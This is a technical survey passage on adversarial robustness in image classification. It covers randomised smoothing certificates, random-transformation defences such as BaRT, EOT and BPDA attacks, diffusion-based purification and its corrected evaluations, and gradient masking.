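The table compares the two guarantees for p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5.

| ℓ2 budget ε | Total variation distance | Lowest probability, simple bound | Lowest probability, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
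| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The correct class keeps its majority up to a radius of 0.52 by the simple bound and σΦ⁻¹(p) = 0.64 by the sharper one. The certificate improves further if the remaining probability is spread over several classes. With p_A for the top class and p_B for the runner-up, the radius is

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

which gives 0.73 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. Cohen and colleagues prove that these two probabilities alone can't support a larger radius. For any longer perturbation, some classifier has the same probabilities and changes its answer.

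The same reasoning limits a targeted EOT attack. If the model assigns the target class to a share p₀ of noisy copies of the original, no perturbation of ℓ2 length ε can raise that share above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + ε/σ). With p₀ = 1% and σ = ε = 0.5, the maximum is 9%. To reach 90%, the attacker needs a perturbation of length at least 1.80. If σ is 0.1, the largest value Athalye and colleagues used for flat images, this minimum falls to 0.36.

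### Many transformations and destructive ones

How much a transformation set weakens an attack depends on how much information the transformations destroy, not on how many there are.

A random rotation between −90° and 90° can take infinitely many angles, but the perturbation rotates with the image and remains in it. Except in special cases, no rotated view of the attacked image is identical to any rotated view of the original. The total variation distance between the two distributions of views is then 1, so the bound does not rule out an attack. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked 1,000 ImageNet images that were randomly rotated within this range before classification. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, untargeted attacks succeeded 100% of the time and targeted attacks 99%. The simulated 3D objects of Athalye and colleagues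 had to fool the classifier at any rotation, and their average success rate was still 83.4%.

A distance of 1 between the two sets of views does not guarantee that an attack exists. A change too faint to affect the model can be enough to separate them, and the changes required under different transformations may conflict, as they do when gradients point in opposite directions. Such conflicts depend on the model, but no model can use information that the transformations have removed.

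Coarse rounding, by contrast, can erase a perturbation. Suppose software turns every value below 0.5 to black and every other value to white. If no value in the image lies within ε of 0.5, every input in the ℓ∞ ball produces the same picture. Images with many mid-grey values are less safe. If the values are spread evenly and ε is 8/255, the attacker can push about 6% of them across the threshold, and rounding then enlarges each of these small changes to the full pixel range.

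Blur weakens fine patterns more than broad ones. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of b pixels multiplies the height of a wave that repeats every L pixels by exp(−2π²b²/L²). With b = 2, a wave that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 0.7% of its height. A perturbation of 8 levels shrinks to 0.06 of a level, and rounding to 8 bits then removes nearly all of it. The rounding matters because blur alone only makes the pattern fainter, and a sufficiently sensitive model could still react to it. An attacker who expects this blur can switch to broader patterns, since a wave that repeats every 32 pixels keeps 93% of its height. With b = 20, the 32-pixel wave disappears too.

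Everyday image processing is often much milder than the transformations that no single input can survive. *PREEMPT* (2026) tested perturbations and watermarks that protect pictures against AI editing. JPEG compression, Gaussian blur and changes in brightness or contrast had fairly small effects on them, while cropping and resizing weakened them most.

### Adding noise on purpose

Cohen and colleagues use the noise bound to build a robust classifier. Their method, randomised smoothing, labels an image with the class that an ordinary base classifier predicts most often for noisy copies of it. The certificate requires nothing of the base classifier except its answers, so it works for networks of any size. It proceeds as follows:

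1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and pick the most frequent class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on the class's true probability p, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, certify the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 3 leaves up to a 0.1% chance that the certified radius is too large. The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same class, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the cap is about 3.2σ.

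The sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. The paper trains a second network to predict the class probabilities directly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise using a locally linear approximation of the model. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing in nearly a tenth of the time.

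Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives ImageNet results for ℓ2 radii.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
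| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce matching internal representations for noisier and less noisy copies of the same image, so it can classify a noisy image in one pass. The older approach in the third and fourth rows first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, then runs an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues tested 500 images, so a difference of a point or two between methods means little. They also fine-tuned a separate network for each noise level, so their row probably doesn't describe any single classifier.

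The third row shows zero because, with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies, sampling caps the radius at 1.6. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), who ran the tests in the last three rows, argue in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii. They therefore use a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. This is valid as long as the chosen σ stays the same throughout the certified ball, so the final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Their classifier beats an earlier method of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but it does worse than the fixed σ = 0.5 model at each of those radii and worse than the fixed σ = 1.0 model at 2.0.

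Certificates based on Lipschitz constants, which need no sampling, have also improved on ImageNet. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports an 8% gain over earlier work of that type at an ℓ2 radius of 1.

### Why noise certificates are weak under ℓ∞

Changing each of d values by ε produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so dividing the radius of an ℓ2 certificate by √d converts it into an ℓ∞ certificate. The radius of 0.64 from the example becomes 2.9/255 on a CIFAR-10 image and only 0.4/255 on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

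An ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At a radius of 1.75, the classifier of Sun and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 8.8%. The five-layer network from 2020 described earlier reaches 32.24% at the 8/255 budget. For ImageNet at 4/255, the required ℓ2 radius is 6.1. To certify that radius with 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 1.6, even if the base classifier labelled every noisy copy correctly.

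*Provable Robust Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) explains the difficulty by comparing lengths. In d dimensions, the noise has a length of about σ√d, but the certified radius is at best about 4σ. For the 224-pixel photograph and σ = 0.5, the noise moves the image by about 194 to protect it against a perturbation of at most about 2.

Other kinds of noise don't solve the problem. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove that for a broad class of noise drawn independently for each value, the largest ℓp radius that can be certified for p above 2 shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), or 1/√d for ℓ∞. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate. With noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, the ℓ∞ radius shrinks faster, as 1/d. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) finds a similar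 limit for every certificate that uses only the probability of the correct class under noise.

These results do not settle how much noise a model can tolerate. Cohen and colleagues point out that a larger image stays recognisable at a higher σ, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of the noise. If the side of an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels, averaging 4-by-4 blocks allows four times the σ. The certified ℓ2 radius also grows fourfold, which exactly offsets the growth of √d. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) found in tests on CIFAR-10 that the certified ℓ∞ radius follows σ/√d.

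In practice, the gain from resolution has been modest. The networks of Lei and colleagues certify about 40% of images at a radius of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on ImageNet, although √d is seven times as large for ImageNet. The comparison is rough because ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes.

*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses how a certificate can get past the theoretical limit by using more information about the base classifier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes one such method, which also measures the class probability under a second, truncated noise distribution. This method can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows as √d, which would cancel the loss in converting to ℓ∞. As with relaxed verification, a ball that a noise certificate fails to cover may still contain no adversarial example.

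### Certificates for rotation, blur and brightness

An attacker may also choose a transformation of the whole image instead of changing individual pixels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) reports that random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%. A certificate against this kind of attack guarantees that no brightness change, rotation or blur within a stated range will alter the prediction.

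Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Brightness is resolvable if we ignore clipping at the ends of the pixel range, because adding 0.1 and then 0.2 is the same as adding 0.3. To certify such a transformation, they add the noise to the setting instead of the pixels. An attacker who raises the brightness then only shifts a distribution over one number, so the calculation doesn't depend on the dimension of the image.

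For instance, suppose a classifier takes a vote over random Gaussian brightness shifts with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the top class wins 95% of the votes. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) then certifies every brightness shift up to 0.33. On a CIFAR-10 image, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 18, far beyond any ℓ2 radius in the table above. For blur, Li and colleagues found that an exponential distribution works better than a Gaussian.

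Rotation isn't resolvable, because a computer has to interpolate between pixels each time it rotates an image, so two rotations of 10° don't give exactly the same picture as one of 20°. Li and colleagues rotate the image to many sampled angles and calculate how far, in ℓ2, the image at any angle in between can be from the nearest sample. If the noise certificate around each sample covers that distance, the certificates together cover every angle in the range. They certified 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations of up to 30° either way. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reached 50% for the same range on Restricted ImageNet, a version with fewer classes. *GSmooth* (2022) extended the approach to more complex transformations, and *General Lipschitz* (2023) extended it to combinations of resolvable ones.

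Certificates that use no random sampling have become much faster to compute on small images. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) certified 98.0% of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30° in 0.40 seconds per image, while the older verifier DeepG needed 210.72 seconds for the same result. Changes of camera position are harder to certify. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tested networks from a verification competition, including some for a dataset of traffic signs.

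| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch, 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |

The verifier ran out of time on 178 traffic-sign cases, so the true robustness of some of those networks may be above zero. None of these certificates rules out an attack like the 3D-printed turtle, because they cover rotations of the original image but not of an image that an attacker has repainted.

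### When the class disappears too

Replacing every pixel at random defeats the attacker but reduces the model to guessing. Pinot and colleagues similarly note that a classifier that picks its answers uniformly at random is very robust but "completely inaccurate". The total variation bound applies to any two images, including a cat and a dog. If the distance between their transformed versions is D, no model given one of them at random can identify it correctly more than (1 + D)/2 of the time.

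Noise can still be useful, because perturbations are usually much smaller than the differences between classes. The table is for two images of different classes at an ℓ2 distance of 9 and an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A distance of 9 is a little more than the median distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit.

| Noise σ | Largest change the attacker can make to a success rate | Best possible accuracy on the pair |
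|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38 points | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 10 points | 98.8% |
| 5 | 4 points | 81.6% |
| 20 | 1 point | 58.9% |

Real classifiers lose accuracy much sooner because they must sort new images into many classes rather than tell two known pictures apart. Sun and colleagues tested a fixed CIFAR-10 model on unattacked images and measured an accuracy of 86.6% at σ = 0.25, 73.5% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. Training on transformed images can recover some accuracy, but Gao and colleagues find that it also removes some of the protection.

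Even heavy blur leaves some information about the class. In *Beyond Classification* (2026), a classifier that was right on 87.0% of plain images still scored 57.1% under a Gaussian blur with σ = 70, where guessing would give 6.7%. The remaining clues are probably broad areas of colour and brightness. An attacker can alter those areas too, but an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 limits the shift in a region's average colour to 8 levels.

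## Whether random transformations can protect a model

A defender can try to make the transformation set too wide for an attack to succeed. The defender randomly blurs, crops, recolours or adds noise to each image before the model classifies it, so the attacker needs one perturbation that still works after most of these transformations. Turning every image into static would stop the attack but also prevent the model from recognising anything. A practical defence therefore needs transformations that disrupt perturbations much more than they obscure the objects in the image.

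### The Barrage of Random Transforms

Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many weak defences into one, called BaRT. It has 25 transformations, such as JPEG compression, swirling, zooming and contrast changes, and applies up to ten of them to each image in a random order with random settings. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that k transformations can be chosen from n and ordered in n!/(n − k)! ways. For 5 out of 25, that is about 6.4 million.

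According to *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article by NVIDIA, which took part in the work, the researchers could defeat each transformation every time when it was used alone. The table gives the article's ImageNet results for combinations of transformations.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Top-5 accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
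| ResNet-50 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 78% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, 5 transformations | 65% | 16% | 51% |
| ResNet-50, 10 transformations | 65% | 36% | 57% |

The researchers claimed a 24-fold improvement, which is the ratio of 36% to 1.5%. With ten transformations, targeted attacks never succeeded.

These tests attacked with PGD and EOT, averaging over up to 40 random draws per step. Some transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient, so the attack also used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). This method runs the real transformation but takes the gradient from a differentiable substitute, here a small neural network trained to imitate the transformation.

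NVIDIA attributes the result to the attacker's need to find one perturbation that survives every possible combination of transformations. If no such perturbation exists within the budget, EOT cannot find one. But a search with misleading gradients would have produced the same results even if one did exist.

### Gradients from a poor imitation

Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner tested the second explanation in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022). They rebuilt BaRT because its code and weights weren't public, and trained it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Each attack used 40 steps of PGD with EOT at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and only the source of the gradient varied.

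| Gradient of the transformations | 26 transformations | 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Treated as if they left the image unchanged | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact wherever possible | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Using the imitation networks made the attack weaker than ignoring the transformations altogether. One reason is that each output pixel of such a network depends only on input pixels up to about 11 places away. In an image 224 pixels wide, cropping and then enlarging can move pixels much further than that, so the network can't imitate it. The networks were also trained on unprocessed images, but during an attack most of them received images that other transformations had already altered. Since the gradient passes back through the whole chain, one bad imitation can spoil the gradient.

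These percentages aren't comparable with the original 36%, because Imagenette has ten classes and ImageNet has a thousand. But within the table, attacking with better gradients cut the accuracy that remained under BPDA by about half.

### How gradient variance weakens EOT

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the strongest defence of this type. They used only differentiable transformations, so that the attacker could compute exact gradients. They tuned the strength and frequency of each transformation with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings. The defended model averages its class probabilities over several random draws.

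| Attack | Imagenette, ε = 16/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 81.1% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 85.5% | 61.1% |
| Standard EOT | 70.8% | 33.8% |
| Improved attack | 6.3% | 29.9% |

On Imagenette, the standard attack made a nearly defenceless model look robust, even with exact gradients. The attack was still unreliable because expectation over transformation (EOT) estimates the average gradient from a random sample of transformations, and that estimate varies from one sample to the next.

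A short calculation shows how many draws an attacker needs. As in the calculation for K conditions, suppose that the gradients for different transformations have equal lengths and that every pair has correlation ρ. The cosine of the angle between the average of n sampled gradients and the true average is then about

√( nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ).

A cosine of 1 means that the estimate points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means that it carries no information.

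| Draws per step | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

If ρ = 0.01, a step computed from ten draws is mostly noise. PGD makes this worse under ℓ∞ because it moves every pixel value by the full step size, even when the sign of the gradient for that value is nearly random. The attack can therefore fail even when the ball contains a perturbation that works under nearly every transformation.

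Sitawarin and colleagues cite a bound on the error of such a search after T steps. For smooth, convex problems, the bound is proportional to 1/T + s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient estimate. Averaging n draws divides s by √n, so halving the second term takes four times as many draws or four times as many steps.

Their improved attack makes three changes:

- It averages the model's raw class scores over the draws and maximises the gap between the best wrong class and the true one. Standard EOT averages cross-entropy losses instead, and these gave the most variable gradients of all the options tested.
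- It reduces the part of the gradient that passes through the network's residual blocks, which leaves more weight on the skip connections around them. Gradients through these connections agree better across transformations.
- It adds momentum, so each step also follows the gradients of earlier steps. With a momentum constant of 0.99, a gradient from 69 steps ago still has half its original weight, so the attack averages over many more draws at no extra cost. The optimiser combines six such constants to avoid having to tune one.

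The new optimiser alone reduced accuracy to 23%, and the other two changes without momentum reduced it to 51%. All three changes together reduced it to 6.3%. Even this combined attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

AutoAttack did worst because its component attacks usually stop as soon as the model makes a mistake. This saves time against a fixed model, but a randomized model may have made the mistake only because of the random transformation it happened to apply.

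Sitawarin and colleagues also trained the defended model on adversarial examples. That raised its accuracy under attack to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 but only to 8.7% on Imagenette. Adversarially trained networks without randomness scored up to 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 37.1% on Imagenette. The attack used for training has to be fast, and a fast attack on a highly random model produces weak examples.

### Defences that fall to plain PGD

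Most earlier random defences didn't have enough randomness to cause this problem. Gao and colleagues re-attacked five defences that EOT had already broken, using plain PGD with a single random draw per step. It succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of the images when they tuned its step size and number of steps. One of the defences randomly resized and padded each image. The published EOT attack had used 30,000 gradient computations per image against it, but plain PGD needed only 200.

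Each step of PGD uses a new random transformation, so many small steps already average over the transformations. For the random rotations described in the previous section, 50 steps with one draw each worked exactly as well as 10 steps with five draws each.

EOT helped when the randomness was high. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers that added Gaussian noise to the input. With σ = 0.25, plain PGD did well if it ran for long enough. With σ = 0.5, they compared two attacks that each used 1,000 gradient computations. The attack with 100 steps and ten noise draws per step succeeded on 40.3% of images, while the one with 1,000 steps and one draw per step succeeded on 34.8%.

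An attack with EOT can therefore fail where a better-tuned attack without it would succeed. Readers can tell little about an evaluation's strength from the number of draws per step unless they also know the number of steps and the step size.

### Robustness against invariance

A defender who adds a lot of randomness has to retrain the model on transformed images, or its accuracy on ordinary images will collapse. This retraining also trains the model to be invariant to the transformations. Gao and colleagues call a classifier F invariant to a set of transformations if F(t(x)) = F(x) for every input x and every t in the set. If this held exactly, the transformations would never change the classifier's answer, even on attacked inputs, so every adversarial example that fools F without the transformations would also fool it with them.

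They illustrate the conflict with an example in which each input is a single number. The two classes are equally common, and their inputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of +1 and −1. The undefended classifier predicts the class from the sign of the number. Its accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.84, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An attacker who can shift the number by ε = 0.5 reduces this to Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

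The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ = 1 to each input before classification. This shifts the inputs to the right by 1 on average and increases their standard deviation to √2. If the threshold stays at zero, the classifier gets 92% of the positive class right but only 50% of the negative class. Retraining moves the threshold to 1, which makes accuracy equal for the two classes again, and a majority vote over many draws then cancels the noise.

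| Classifier | Correct before the attack | Still correct, as a share of those | Still correct, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Random shift, not retrained | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Random shift, retrained | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Retrained, majority vote over many draws | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the third column, and by that measure the defence helps most when nobody has adapted the classifier to it. The last column shows the opposite pattern. The attack flips 15% of all inputs for the undefended classifier and only 10% for the unadapted defence, but the random shift lowers accuracy by 13 points before any attack. With σ = 3, the retrained classifier would keep 90% of its correct answers under attack, but only 56% of all inputs would still be correct.

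Their theorem shows that, in this one-dimensional setting, invariance rises and the protection measured in the third column strictly falls as the defender moves the threshold back and adds votes. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but their experiments on Imagenette follow the same pattern. They tested BaRT with up to six transformations, before and after fine-tuning the model on transformed images. Fine-tuning raised ordinary accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks were almost impossible before fine-tuning and much more effective afterwards.

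Gao and colleagues mention one possible exception to this argument. A defended model could be stable on ordinary images and unstable only on attacked ones. An ordinary blur or rotation works the same way on both, so the defender would need processing that depends on what real images look like.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion-based purification is the current attempt to protect models with random transformations. Like the denoising certificates in the previous section, it cleans the image with a diffusion model before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The standard version, DiffPure, adds enough Gaussian noise to mask a small perturbation, then removes the noise with the diffusion model in many small steps. In the *ADBM* (2024) tests, clean accuracy fell and robustness rose steadily as DiffPure added more noise.

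Purification is hard to test because the attacker has to trace the gradient back through the entire denoising process. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness as the reasons AutoAttack had failed against purification. A simpler approach is to treat the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that this suits JPEG compression and simple filters, whose output stays close to the original image, but not diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably.

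Estimates of DiffPure's robustness fell as attacks improved. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) proposed a more reliable test, and *ADBM* later measured DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 45.83% under attack and 90.49% on clean images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with EOT and also found DiffPure weaker than its original evaluation suggested.

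Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published the most thorough re-evaluation, *DiffBreak* (2024; presented at NeurIPS 2025, revised 2026), and found errors in every earlier implementation of the exact gradient. For example, rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one, and some code left out the gradient through parts of the defence. With these errors fixed, ten attack steps reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% previously under the same type of test.

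That test purifies the final attacked image only once, so chance affects the outcome. A stricter measure purifies it ten times and counts the image as robust only if the classifier is right every time. The table gives this measure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is a variant of DiffPure that steers the denoising towards the input. The earlier figures come from *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) and the later ones from Kassis and colleagues.

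| Attack | DiffPure, earlier | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, earlier | GDMP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient attack | 31.1% | 17.2% | 36.9% | 7.0% |
| DiffAttack | 33.8% | 15.6% | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| DiffHammer | 22.7% | 10.2% | 27.5% | 7.8% |

(The table in *DiffBreak* swaps the two earlier figures in the first row.)

The ten-purification measure is harsh even without an attacker. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests, DiffPure classified clean images correctly 91.0% of the time on average, but it was right all ten times on only 76.6% of them. Kassis and colleagues therefore also took a majority vote over the purified copies. With the vote, DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy against the standard attack, and GDMP kept 16.8%. Voting makes purification considerably stronger, but DiffPure is still far below the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which reaches 73.71% at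 this budget.

The largest correction concerned MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide. The original evaluation reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its attack had no meaningful gradient, because differentiating through the guidance requires second derivatives that standard software turns off by default. With working gradients, the majority vote was right on 25.78% of images, and all 128 purified copies were classified correctly for only 2.73%. The second standard is extreme, since even a classifier that is right 99% of the time on independent draws would get all 128 right only 28% of the time.

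Kassis and colleagues reduced the majority vote's accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% with another attack that uses learned filters to spread smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. Denoising removes these broad patterns less easily than fine ones. But the attack limits a measure of perceived difference instead of an ℓp norm, so its images may lie outside the standard ball. The result shows that purification fails against subtle changes in general, but it doesn't refute a claim about robustness at 8/255.

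Newer purifiers try to repair these weaknesses. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) adjusts the image itself, guided by the diffusion model's predictions at several noise levels, and reports higher robust accuracy than earlier purifiers. It also warns that such a defence can look far more robust than it is if the attack doesn't differentiate through this inner adjustment. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise and tests the result with 20 draws per step on 512 images.

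### A dispute over averaging

Wang, Fu and colleagues attribute part of purification's apparent strength to EOT. They assume that one perturbation can defeat many of the possible purifications, while each of the others requires a different perturbation. When EOT averages the gradients, those from the other purifications pull the average away from a perturbation that would defeat the many. Their attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives those more weight.

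At 8/255 it reduced DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.5%, while PGD with EOT left 52.7%. Doubling the number of draws from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by only another 1.4 points. Two attacks designed to reduce gradient variance left 50.6% and 59.1%, so lower variance did not help here the way it had against random image transformations. If the draws do conflict, estimating their average more precisely would still give the wrong direction.

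Kassis and colleagues disagree, proving that an attack with exact gradients steers the diffusion model as well as the classifier, so the division into vulnerable and safe purifications isn't fixed. With corrected gradients and a majority vote, DiffHammer's selective weighting beat the standard attack on DiffPure by only 3 images out of 256, and it did clearly worse on GDMP. When a single failure in ten was enough, it beat the standard attack on DiffPure by 18 images, a difference Kassis and colleagues attribute to chance. But an attack that concentrates on some of the purifications may well be better at causing one mistake than at changing a majority vote.

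*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that researchers still debate how to treat randomness in these tests. The right measure depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

### An attacker who tries again

If a randomized model classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p each time, it survives N independent attempts with probability p^N. With p = 0.95, it survives ten attempts 60% of the time and fifty attempts 8% of the time. A model without randomness gives the same answer every time, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the image.

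In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested how much of the protection comes from randomness. They replaced the random noise in three defences with noise that was the same for every prediction, then attacked both versions. DiffPure scored 88% with random noise, 67% with one fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it matched the score of the random version.

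Better attacks have since made the 88% figure obsolete, so the comparison matters more than the absolute numbers. It suggests that most of DiffPure's measured resistance came from the denoising rather than from the attacker's uncertainty about the noise. For classifiers that vote over noisy copies of an image, the fixed and random versions became equally robust at about five copies.

### Where the defender has a case

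All these attackers knew the model and the transformations. An attacker who has to learn about them through queries is much weaker, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the model returns only a label, and a small change to the perturbation raises its success rate from 50% to 52%. To detect this improvement with reasonable confidence, the attacker needs about 5,000 queries for each version of the perturbation. A limit on queries could make such a search impractical. Random defences probably help most in this setting, but the original BaRT paper didn't test it, as *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) points out.

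Keeping a defence secret can also help. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), AutoAttack reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to 0%, and purifying the same attacked images restored it to 65.6%. The attacker had not prepared for the purifier. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested attackers who knew about the defence. It attacked web-shop pages that AI agents read, using 60 pages for each simple defence.

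| Defence | Accuracy, attacker unaware of it | Accuracy, attacker prepared for it |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |

With so few pages, the percentages are imprecise, but the drop is large in both rows. Gao and colleagues note that an attacker can often work out a hidden transformation from the model's answers and then run EOT on a private copy. A defender can make this harder by changing the transformations over time. Kassis and colleagues suggest using purifiers whose random process the attacker can't observe, as long as the benefit doesn't come from gradient masking.

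The computing time an attack needs is another obstacle. NVIDIA estimates that its attacks on BaRT took a total of almost a year of computing on one of its DGX machines, and argues that a defence can work by requiring too much computation to break. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier started from 64 images and occupied two A100 processors for two days. This would deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial examples, but not someone who needs only one. The improved attack on random transformations also shows that a better optimiser can quickly reduce the computation needed.

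Randomised smoothing doesn't depend on any of these obstacles, because its noise certificate covers every attack within the stated radius.

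## Telling an empty ball from a failed search

When an attack fails on an image that no certificate covers, the perturbation ball may be empty, meaning that it contains no adversarial example, or the search may have missed one. Signs of a failed search often appear in the gradients, the loss across steps, or the results at other budgets.

### Losses that saturate

PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, this gradient is as large as the gradient of the margin multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class and the margin is its lead in the scores before they are converted to probabilities. The gradient therefore shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the true class. At a margin of 5, 1 − p is 0.0067. Multiplying all the scores by 30 raises the margin to 150 and lowers 1 − p to about 10⁻⁶⁵. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store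 a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so 1 − p is rounded to zero.

The ℓ∞ version of PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it works even when the gradient is very small. When the gradient is exactly zero, however, PGD doesn't change the image. The model with the multiplied scores gives every image the same label as before, so it has exactly the same adversarial examples. This is a simple case of gradient masking, because only the attack has become weaker.

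Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and dividing the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective. Their own version of PGD, using cross-entropy loss, reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%. A targeted version with a different loss reduced it to 41.16%.

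That loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the lead of the true class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 9, 4 and −1, the ratio is 5/10. Multiplying the scores by 30 gives 150/300, the same ratio. DLR has a weakness when the scores are nearly equal, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes one defence with nearly equal scores. An attack with DLR left it 20% accurate, while the same attack with cross-entropy left it 2% accurate.

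### Gradients that are missing or misleading

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design, and describe three kinds. Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the model. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a row, so the attacker has to trace the gradient through a very long calculation.

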